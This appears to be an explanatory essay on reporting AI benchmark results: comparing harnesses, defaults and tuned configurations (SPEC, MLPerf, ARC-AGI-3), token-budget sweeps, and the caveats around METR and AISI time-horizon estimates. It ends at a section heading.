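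To find out how much the software contributed, METR ran five models on the original tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Two models, o3 and GPT-4o, did significantly better in Vivaria, but METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation explained most of the overall change.

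Re-testing models on a revised benchmark prevents misleading comparisons between old and new scores. METR's January table has no version 1.1 estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader who compared its old figure of 122 minutes with GPT-5's new figure of 214 would put GPT-5 75% ahead, although GPT-5 led by only 13% on the old version. METR could not re-test every model because some were no longer publicly available and the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness. A tester who expects to revise a benchmark should therefore re-run the models that matter before their providers withdraw them.

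Even within one version, the wording has to stay modest. METR (2026) warned a week before the release that its estimates had historically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. Errors are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models, but METR still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR's setup is thus better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what any one model can do.

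A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Evaluators can therefore safely claim "a longer horizon on these tasks" but not "ten times as capable."

Models also become too capable for the tasks to measure them reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and by May METR was marking measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update published in November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*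 (2026).

### What an ordinary user will get

Most users never write a harness or raise a token budget. To estimate the performance they will get, the tester should use the product as sold, with default settings and no improvements that a new customer would not have. The report needs a date because defaults, such as Claude's effort level, change from one model to the next.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the settings. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. A user who has to hand the work to someone else will usually judge it as a whole too.

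### One result, four sentences

A hypothetical coding product lets customers choose a model and by default stops each task at 1 million tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. In November 2026, a tester runs Model A at default settings on 200 private repair tasks, with one attempt at each. It solves 60 of them, or 30%, including 44 within the first 500,000 tokens of the attempt. Under the same settings, Model B solves 36, or 18%.

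The tester could correctly write any of these:

- **Capability:** "Model A solved 30% of these tasks with up to 1 million tokens per attempt in the default harness. The score was still rising, so this is a lower bound on what the model can do."
- **Comparison:** "Model A solved 30% of these tasks and Model B solved 18%, in the same harness with the same 1-million-token budget."
- **Ordinary use:** "In November 2026, a user who left the settings alone could expect Model A to complete about 30% of repair tasks like these at the first attempt."

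The tester knows only that Model A did not solve 70% of these tasks in one attempt with that harness and budget, so writing that the model "is unable to solve" them would be incorrect.

The capability sentence is true but weak, because the tester did not try to elicit the model's best performance. A serious capability claim would need a new run with a better harness and a larger budget. The comparison is stronger, because the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points with 200 tasks per model. Model A's lead is therefore probably real at this budget, though Model B might overtake it at 10 million tokens.

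The sentence about ordinary use holds only because the product stops at 1 million tokens. The 30% is also a rate for the tasks as a group, and the chance of success on a single task can differ from it. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Choosing the claim before the run

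A developer could exploit these distinctions by choosing whichever claim suits it, even if every score is accurate and correctly labelled. For example, it might advertise a strongly elicited score to customers, then cite a much lower score at default settings in a safety report as evidence that the same model is harmless.

The best protection is to settle the claim before the run. The tester would write down the question, the tasks, the settings, the largest compute budget and the wording for each possible outcome, and leave a dated copy with someone outside the company. A developer that had planned a capability test could not then present a disappointing result as a test of ordinary use. Choosing the harness on separate practice tasks, as METR does, also keeps the tester from picking whichever harness did best in the main test.

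This does not stop a developer from trying several setups in private and registering only the one it already knows will look good. An outside evaluator with unseen tasks makes that harder. It would also help if the people relying on the result chose the claim it is meant to support. A regulator worried about misuse should ask for strong elicitation, even if the developer would prefer to report something else. Computer buyers similarly rely on SPEC's rules rather than each seller's idea of a fair test.

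Keeping a setup fixed for years also gives developers time to prepare for it, as database vendors did with TPC-D. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 stood, and that the topics were public. A company could raise its model's time horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. Developers have much less to train for when a claim is registered shortly before a single run on private tasks.

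## Reporting a common configuration beside a tuned one

A benchmark usually contains many tasks, and the tester must choose between using the same settings for all of them and tuning the settings for each. Tuning usually raises the score, and either choice can be honest. Since the 1990s, SPEC's compromise has been to publish a base score from a common configuration and, optionally, a peak score from tuned ones. AI evaluators can do the same, but they first have to decide what the common configuration should be. A dispute over one AI benchmark in the summer of 2026 showed how much that decision matters.

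### Base and peak in SPEC CPU 2026

For a base score, SPEC requires a tester to use the same compiler and options, in the same order, for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. The running conditions must match too, so a tester cannot give one program larger memory pages or more threads than another. For a peak score, the tester may choose the options and running conditions separately for each program.

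Peak also permits feedback-directed optimisation, in which the tester compiles a program, runs it to record which parts of the code execute most often, and compiles it again using that record. The recording run may use only a training input that SPEC supplies, not the input for the timed run. Base excludes this technique and also excludes assertion flags, which are unsafe options that make a compiler assume a program has some particular property.

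Every option allowed in base is also allowed in peak, so a tester who does not want to tune anything can publish the base figure as both scores. A peak figure does not automatically qualify as base. SPEC makes base compulsory and peak optional. Its website never shows a peak score without the base score, and a company that publishes a peak score elsewhere has to supply the base score on request. If a report contains both, they must come from a single run of SPEC's tools, with base run first. This stops a tester from pairing a base score with a peak score from another day, when the machine may have been set up differently.

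SPEC intends base for users who care about speed but do not want to spend time tuning individual programs or preparing training inputs. Base is useful to a university computing centre whose researchers bring hundreds of different programs, while a company that runs one simulation day and night, and can spend weeks on its compiler options, will learn more from peak.

The gap between the two scores suggests how much tuning might help, but it can greatly understate the gain on individual programs. If tuning makes three of the 14 programs in a suite 20% faster and does nothing for the rest, peak will be only about 4% above base, because the overall score is a geometric mean. A buyer whose program resembles one of those three could gain much more, and SPEC's reports help by listing the peak options for each program.

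Some of these details apply to AI evaluations almost unchanged. A tester who writes a special prompt for each kind of task should develop the prompts on practice tasks, not the scored ones. The common and tuned runs should also use the same model version and take place close together, since a provider can change a hosted model or its defaults between runs.

### What MLPerf holds equal

MLPerf, MLCommons' set of speed tests, also has a stricter and a looser class of results. Submitters rewrite a reference program to suit their hardware, and the rules limit how far they may depart from it. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the Closed division requires the same AI model as the reference program, so that buyers can compare hardware or software frameworks directly. The Open division allows a different model or retraining.

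"The same model" needs a definition, because every submitter writes different code. Kanter's 2021 slides on MLPerf define it as mathematical equivalence to the reference model. A submitter may reorganise the calculation, but a model that is not equivalent belongs in Open, even if the difference is small. Dell Technologies writes that in version 2.1 of the rules for running trained models, Closed allowed calibration for quantisation (storing a model's numbers in fewer bits to save time and memory) but not retraining to recover accuracy. An Open submission had to state its accuracy and response time.

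Kanter's slides also describe a way to prevent tuning from deciding the result. Submitters could adjust only the hyperparameters (settings of the training process) on an approved list, and only to approved values. After the deadline, they could see each other's submissions, borrow a rival's values and resubmit. A company therefore gained little from finding a good setting that its competitors had missed. AI evaluators could similarly let a provider rerun its model after seeing which general settings helped other providers' models.

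Under SPEC's base rules, each vendor picks one configuration and uses it for all the programs. In MLPerf's Closed division, all the competitors use the same model. An AI evaluation cannot copy the Closed division directly because it compares models, so it has to fix some other parts instead, such as the harness, the budget or the price.

MLPerf's labelling is easier to copy. Open results are legitimate, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares one with a Closed result to name the divisions in the main text, table or figure and say why the Open result would not qualify as Closed. An AI report could similarly include a sentence such as "Model B could run its own code during the test and Model A could not" beside the scores rather than in an appendix.

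### ARC-AGI-3's first harness

ARC-AGI-3 became the clearest test of these ideas for AI. Its games, which come without instructions, take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has a handful of keys and sometimes a pointer. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each level by comparing the number of actions the model took with a human baseline:

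level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model gets 1% for that level. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline. When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with a score of 0.50%.

ARC Prize planned to give every model the same short prompt and no tools because harnesses had given uneven results on its public games. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of those games and then tried them on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The paper concludes that a harness built by people who know some of the games measures the builders' ingenuity and may be useless on games they have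 not seen. It therefore says the official leaderboard will not use a harness.

Some software still had to pass the game to the model, so there was a harness in the ordinary sense, and its design included decisions about memory. After each action, it kept the model's visible reply and discarded the model's private reasoning. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages. Neither decision addressed the problem the Duke experiment had revealed, which was that knowledge of the games could get into the harness.

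### What two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) describes the effect of these decisions on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The game records showed that the model thought for a long time before each action but made little progress. It had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. As the history grew, it also lost access to the early moves.

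OpenAI then ran the games through its own Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, with two settings turned on. Retained reasoning kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and compaction condensed old messages instead of dropping them. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

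"Tripled" may overstate the change, because the scoring formula squares efficiency. A model that finished the same levels in 41% fewer actions would multiply its score by the same 2.9. The game with six completed levels shows that some of the gain came from a new ability to finish levels. Whatever the exact proportion, the original harness had limited the model's performance.

One score was measured with both settings off and the other with both on, so the difference between them doesn't show how much each setting contributed. Four runs would be enough to show this: neither setting, retained reasoning alone, compaction alone, and both. A tester who changes several things at once should report the runs with each change alone if the budget allows, since a reader may be able to use only one of them.

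Press coverage then mixed up the task sets. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 38.3% comes from the public games, whereas the official leaderboard uses a semi-private set that only ARC Prize can run. The 38.3% should therefore be compared with 13.3%. The claim about Opus 5 compares two models on different games in different harnesses, so it does not show which model is better. Readers cannot correct for the difference in games, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public set as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes it as harder than the semi-private set.

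François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI by rejecting harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepts general-purpose API settings if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API customer can use them. Chollet acknowledged that this creates "a potential parity issue", since each provider will have different settings, but accepted this as long as reports clearly state the settings and the cost.

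Retained reasoning and compaction meet these conditions because OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding agent and offers them to all developers. The Duke harness does not meet them. SPEC similarly bans benchmark specials and requires that customers be able to obtain whatever a tester used.

ARC Prize defended its standardised approach as fair to every provider, but The Decoder noted an unresolved dispute over whether the organisation had accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If so, the models received the same prompt but differed in what memory they had. Evaluators who claim to use a common harness should therefore name the interface they used for each model, because two interfaces can treat the same instructions differently.

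### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize began reporting its Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses side by side in September 2026, with its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Only the adapter has the two settings that had helped GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
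|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The adapter scored 36 to 81 percentage points higher than Standard at every effort level and cost 34% to 60% less. Even its worst run beat the best Standard run and was cheaper. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. That comparison covers only 167 of the 480 possible combinations of game and effort level, and it leaves out the games that Astra could solve only with the adapter.

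ARC Prize's headline compares scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. Each is the best of six runs, but they come from different effort levels. The scores are 62.7% and 98.6% at max effort, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high effort. The conclusion here is the same either way, but mixing effort levels could change it if the gap were narrower. It is safer to compare harnesses at the same effort level and report the best scores separately.

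High effort's one-point lead over max in the adapter may be chance, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run.

The harness also affected how much reasoning effort seemed to matter. For the same model on the same games, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort levels in the Standard harness but stayed within 3.2 points in the adapter, partly because a score close to 100% has no room to rise. A statement that "more reasoning helps" therefore needs to name the harness as well as the effort levels.

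### Where the parallel with base and peak fails

ARC Prize's Standard harness and adapter resemble base and peak in one respect, since ARC Prize publishes a labelled score for each, and the two scores measure different things. The Standard score shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it.

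By SPEC's definitions, though, the adapter is much closer to base. SPEC lets a vendor use its own compiler for a base score, as long as the options stay the same for every program. The adapter likewise uses OpenAI's features for OpenAI's model and applies them to every game. A peak configuration would adjust the prompt or the tools for each game. The Standard harness is like requiring every vendor to use the same compiler, which SPEC does not do.

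SPEC has a rule for something like retained reasoning. Some computers adapt to a program while it is running, for example by rearranging its code. SPEC considers at least some of these methods suitable for base because they need no special settings from the user. But it does not allow the computer to carry information about a specific program over to the next run. Applied to ARC-AGI-3, this rule would let a model keep its own reasoning within a game, but not start a game with information from an earlier attempt.

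The adapter also takes almost no extra work, unlike tuning for a peak score. An OpenAI customer only has to turn on two settings, and GPT-5.6 keeps its reasoning by default. A developer who wanted to reproduce the original ARC-AGI-3 harness's behaviour would have to write software to discard reasoning. In the Astra test, doing so would have cost the developer more and produced a lower score. SPEC's base therefore represents ordinary users fairly well, but the common harness does not.

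The Standard harness can also skew comparisons between models. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available. A model that has learned to write everything important into its visible replies has an advantage in the Standard harness, even if it is no better at working out the games. The Astra results show that the harness can put one model at a large disadvantage, but not whether this changes the ranking. The Standard harness still ranks models correctly if every provider's model gains about 36 points from its own adapter, but not if some gain 36 and others 5. ARC Prize intends to report both harnesses from now on, which should make it possible to check.

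The Standard harness is still worth running. ARC Prize's stated reason is that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes. A more practical reason is that people can read the notes. The adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, and a provider could change how it works without telling anyone. A customer who needs a readable record, or wants to switch providers halfway through a long job, might reasonably care more about the Standard score of 62.7%.

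### The charge that SPEC's configurations are arbitrary

Any common configuration is open to the objection that its settings are arbitrary. In *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation Outcomes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticize SPEC CPU 2017 for fixing some settings without good reason ("arbitrary specificity") and leaving others, such as the compiler and the operating system, undefined ("arbitrary ambiguity").

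For the first charge, Wang and colleagues ran SPEC's 43 programs on an Intel-type processor and an ARM processor. They varied the compiler's optimisation level and the number of copies or threads, and kept everything else the same. Performance on the Intel-type processor alone varied by a factor of 74.49. The Intel-type processor won 441 of the 946 comparisons and the ARM processor won 505, and for 19 of the programs the winner could easily change with the settings. They recommend treating all valid configurations as equally important, testing a sample of them and reporting the results with confidence intervals.

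The 74-fold range is less damaging than it looks, partly because some of the settings ran a single copy or thread on a processor that can run 56 threads at once, which leaves most of it idle. Wang and colleagues also treat one optimisation level, with as many copies as the processor has threads, as SPEC's recommendation. SPEC's current rules let the tester choose the optimisation level and the number of copies, provided the choices are the same for every program in base. A competent tester would avoid most of the slow settings, and a buyer has little use for an average that includes them.

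SPEC acknowledges that compilation can range from no optimisation to rewriting the source code, and that any point in that range "might seem arbitrary" to people interested in a different one. It therefore allows two points. Their exact position matters less than SPEC setting the rule before anyone tests, which prevents vendors from picking the point that suits their own machines.

The charge of ambiguity is harder to dismiss. On the Intel-type processor, Wang and colleagues measured performance 1.4 times as high with Intel's compiler as with the free compiler GCC. Two base scores can therefore differ because of the compilers even if the processors are equally fast. SPEC responds that it measures the compiler on purpose, along with the processor and memory, because a buyer will use all of them together. That justifies the score for someone buying a whole system, but not for someone who wants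 to know which chip is faster.

SPEC has partly addressed this objection by adding a compiler category to its 2026 reports to encourage results with open-source compilers. Each report now shows whether the compilers came from a vendor or an open community. AI reports could label the harness the same way, as the provider's own or as open software that anyone can inspect.

Evaluators can also use the sampling that Wang and colleagues propose to check a conclusion. An evaluator who finds that Model A beats Model B can repeat part of the test with a different effort level and a second harness. If the order changes, the evaluator should report the change and state the settings alongside any claim about which model won.

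### Writing an AI base rule

An AI version of SPEC's base must specify what should be equal between models from different companies, a decision SPEC can leave to its vendors. There are four obvious candidates.

**Using the same harness** for every model is the best choice when the question is about the models themselves, because no provider can gain from better surrounding software. It is also fair to openly available models that have no provider to build memory features for them, and old results stay comparable as long as the harness does not change. The drawback, as the ARC-AGI-3 episode showed, is that a harness that looks neutral can suit one company's training methods and not another's, and nobody may notice until the company with the low score complains.

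**The same token budget** for every model is easy to enforce and doesn't restrict how each model uses its tokens. But tokens are a poor common measure for models of different sizes, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The limit also favours some harnesses. Astra needed about half as many tokens with the adapter, so a tight budget would have stopped it much sooner in the Standard harness.

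A common configuration can give each model the same amount of money. Buyers budget in money, and prices reflect differences in model size that token counts miss. A spending limit also rewards providers for making their models more efficient by any means. But prices are commercial decisions. A company can cut them shortly before a test, and a fair comparison may be out of date three months later. Spending limits are also hard to keep as tasks get longer. ARC Prize's policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, yet all 12 Astra runs cost more than that.

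**Each provider's defaults.** Running each model at its provider's defaults comes closest to SPEC's base and to what most customers receive. No provider can complain that the tester set up its model badly. But providers choose defaults partly to control their own costs, and one company's default effort may be medium while another's is high. A provider could also raise its defaults just before an important test. GPT-5.6 retains reasoning by default, but OpenAI describes compaction as something developers enable, so a rule based strictly on defaults would leave out a feature that OpenAI uses in its own products. "The provider's documented recommendation on a stated date" is more precise than "defaults".

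No single choice works for every claim, but a combination can cover most reports. The base score would use each provider's recommended general-purpose settings, with the same limit on tokens or money for all models. A shared harness would serve as a check whenever the report compares companies. A rule along these lines might read:

- The tester runs each model in one configuration for every task in the benchmark. This covers the model version, effort level, prompt, tools, memory features and budget.
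- Provider features qualify if the provider has documented them, offers them to all customers and did not develop them for the benchmark.
- The tester fixes the configuration before seeing any scored task, and may change it for a single task only if that task cannot run otherwise.
- A report that compares providers also gives results for every model in one shared harness.
- Any result with settings chosen for particular tasks is a tuned score, and it may not appear without the base score.

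The last of these comes from SPEC's experience in 1994, when the baseline was optional and vendors left it out. ARC Prize's written policy is looser, stating only that ARC Prize "may" report results under the two conditions.

The shared-harness requirement is the most expensive to meet. Running Astra at max effort in both harnesses cost about $43,000. A tester who cannot afford that could use the shared harness on a random sample of tasks, compare the two configurations on those tasks only, and report the sample size. A few dozen games would clearly show a gap as wide as Astra's.

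A report can give both results in one sentence, such as this one for Astra: "At max effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on the semi-private games with OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction, for $17,332, and 62.7% in the shared Standard harness, for $26,098."

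## Measuring performance over a range of budgets

A base score and a tuned score each describe performance at only one budget, while a budget sweep shows how a model does with more tokens or fewer. The sweep doesn't need a separate run for each budget. An attempt allowed up to 10 million tokens passes through every smaller budget, so a tester who keeps a good log can read the result at each of them from the same run.

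### How to run a sweep

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published the formulas behind a large sweep at AISI. A tester can follow their method in five steps:

1. Set a token cap well above the benchmark's usual budget, and raise any limit on turns or time that would end an attempt sooner.
2. For each attempt, log every submitted answer with its score and the tokens used up to that point. Also log why the attempt ended.
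3. Work out what share of attempts had succeeded by each budget, and plot it against tokens on a logarithmic scale, so that equal distances represent equal multiples.
4. Mark the budget that published results on the benchmark usually use.
5. Calculate how fast the curve is still rising at the cap.

A sensible cap depends on the length of the tasks. AISI's rough guide, based on cyber and software work, is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. Tasks vary a lot around that trend, so the tester should try a few practice tasks before setting the cap.

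To build the curve, let s_i be the best score that attempt i reached, and κ_i the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The curve for that attempt is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve for the benchmark is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ S_i(t).

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, s_i is 1 or 0. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 0.8 million tokens, a second after 6 million, and a third never. The curve is zero up to 0.8 million tokens, one third from there to 6 million, and two thirds afterwards. It cannot fall, because each attempt keeps its best score even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This scoring overstates performance for a model whose users would see only the last answer.

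METR (2026) points out in its July note that reading small-budget scores from a long run can mislead, because an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. If the model knows it has 10 million tokens, its score after 1 million may be lower than in a run capped at 1 million from the start. METR does not know how large the effect is. The report should state whether the model knew its budget. A tester can check the effect by running a sample of tasks with the lower cap.

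Running each budget separately avoids this problem, but average scores can still mislead if they include only finished attempts. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a smaller model's average score fell as its budget rose because the larger budget let some weaker attempts finish and be scored. The drop disappeared when the comparison included only settings with at least three finished attempts at every budget (0.81 at the short budget and 0.82 at the long one). Counting unfinished attempts as failures prevents this problem, as long as the tester also reports how many there were.

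The usual budget for the fourth step can be hard to find. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources and found no token budget in 42 of them, no time limit in 47 and no cap on turns in 57. For leaderboards that limit time or turns instead of tokens, the team measured how many tokens its own models had used by the point where the limit would have stopped them.

For the last step, they compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

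g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, gives g, the gain in points per tenfold increase. If a model scores 59% at 5 million tokens and 62% at 10 million, g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. At that rate, the model would score about 72% at 100 million tokens, but g is measured only between 5 and 10 million and does not show that the rate will continue.

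McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if g is below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points in the last doubling of the budget. They call this a descriptive convention, and on a small benchmark it is very sensitive to single attempts. With 12 tasks and five attempts at each, one attempt that first succeeds in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the score and makes g equal 5.5. A tester should therefore report the number of late successes as well as g.

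### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The main experiment covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple harness with compaction and could submit answers repeatedly. Each model made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five without. The table gives the average gain between the top of the usual range of budgets and the cap. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

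| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
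| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The raw gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by very different multiples. TerminalBench scores rose only 1.3 points, but the cap was only 1.4 times the usual maximum. Per tenfold increase in budget, they rose almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at its cap. HealthBench scores barely rose, even though the budget grew 625-fold.

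The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This wording is ambiguous, because a 25% increase on a score of 40% could mean a new score of 50% or 65%. Reports should therefore state gains in percentage points.

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is almost as large as the gain, so the average is a poor guide to what any one model will gain. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points equals about one and a half problems. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may also have seen those public problems in training. The usual budget for Humanity's Last Exam is also unclear because the paper gives it as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another. These are nearly the same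 for a single reply to a short question, but not after several submissions.

McFadyen and colleagues present their gains as a lower bound, because a more elaborate harness might use the tokens better. For the same reason, they do not conclude that medical questions are inherently unresponsive to compute. Their scores come from samples of at most 100 tasks run under unusual rules, so they are not directly comparable with published results.

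The study also compared newer models with older ones on the same five benchmarks and one of AISI's cyber benchmarks. Newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six. They solved tasks within their reach more consistently on five, but used significantly fewer tokens to do so on only four. Much of the progress was therefore on harder tasks. These tend to need large budgets, so a test that keeps last year's cap can miss that progress.

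### Cyber tasks and time horizons

The evidence for large budgets is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The performance of older models usually levelled off early, which gave evaluators little reason to pay for longer runs, but this began to change with models released around November 2025.

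McFadyen and colleagues reused data from this line of work, including 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

They also include The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack that no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. It has 32 steps, and the score is the share of steps completed. Three of the five models were still making progress at the cap of 100 million tokens. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. Their growth at the cap is similar even though their scores are very different, so a report should always give g together with the score.

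The token budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can handle. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' horizons from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI uses an 80% success rate, stricter than METR's usual 50%, so the two organisations' figures are not comparable.

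Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so it also made progress look faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026, using the lower budget, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before its July analysis, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million on the same tasks. The doubling time was 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Reports of a doubling time should therefore state the token budget.

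### When two curves cross

Consider again the two hypothetical coding models that scored 30% and 18% on 200 tasks at 1 million tokens. Suppose the tester raises the cap to 10 million and gets these results:

| Tokens per attempt | 0.5 million | 1 million | 3 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 22% | 30% | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Model B | 9% | 18% | 34% | 42% | 52% |

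Model A leads by 12 points at 1 million tokens, but Model B leads by 12 points at 10 million. Both leads are larger than the margin of error, which is about 8 points at the lower budget and 10 at the higher. The curves cross just below 4 million tokens. At the cap, Model A is gaining about 3 points per tenfold increase in tokens and Model B about 33.

The choice of budget therefore determines which model scores higher. Model A's developer could test with a cap of 1 million tokens and Model B's developer with a cap of 10 million, and each could publish accurate scores showing its own model ahead. A customer whose product stops at 1 million tokens should still buy Model A, while someone assessing what a determined attacker could do should worry more about Model B.

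Curves also cross in practice. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models on three sets of questions, with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 92.3% and no other model scored above 80.2%. The top model also changed on the other two sets, although GPT-OSS's final leads there were too small to be conclusive.

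These budgets are very small by current standards, and the limit cut off longer answers, so the early reversals largely reflect which model finishes sooner. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-OSS led at 4,096 tokens with about 71%, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the problems that all four models finished. A buyer with a strict limit would want the results at that limit, while a researcher interested in reasoning would want the results on problems every model finished.

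Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that on 3% to 19% of all questions in a set, depending on the model and the set, a model answered correctly at one limit and wrongly at a higher one, even when they counted only finished answers. They attribute this to overthinking. But they set the temperature to zero, which should make a model produce the same output each time, so raising the limit should not change an answer that was already complete. Random variation between runs may explain many of these wrong answers, and repeating the runs several times at each limit would show how many.

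Among larger agents, an early lead may shrink without reversing. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same model on a shape-packing problem. AdaEvolve, which keeps a pool of candidate programs and mutates them, led the ordinary coding agent Kimi Code by more than 300 Elo points at about 100,000 tokens. Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons, and a 300-point lead means having the better solution about 85% of the time. Kimi Code caught up after roughly 1 million tokens, and the two were nearly even, within about 20 points, at the last budget where both had results. A test at 100,000 tokens alone would have greatly overstated AdaEvolve's lead at larger budgets.

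### Flat curves that are not plateaus

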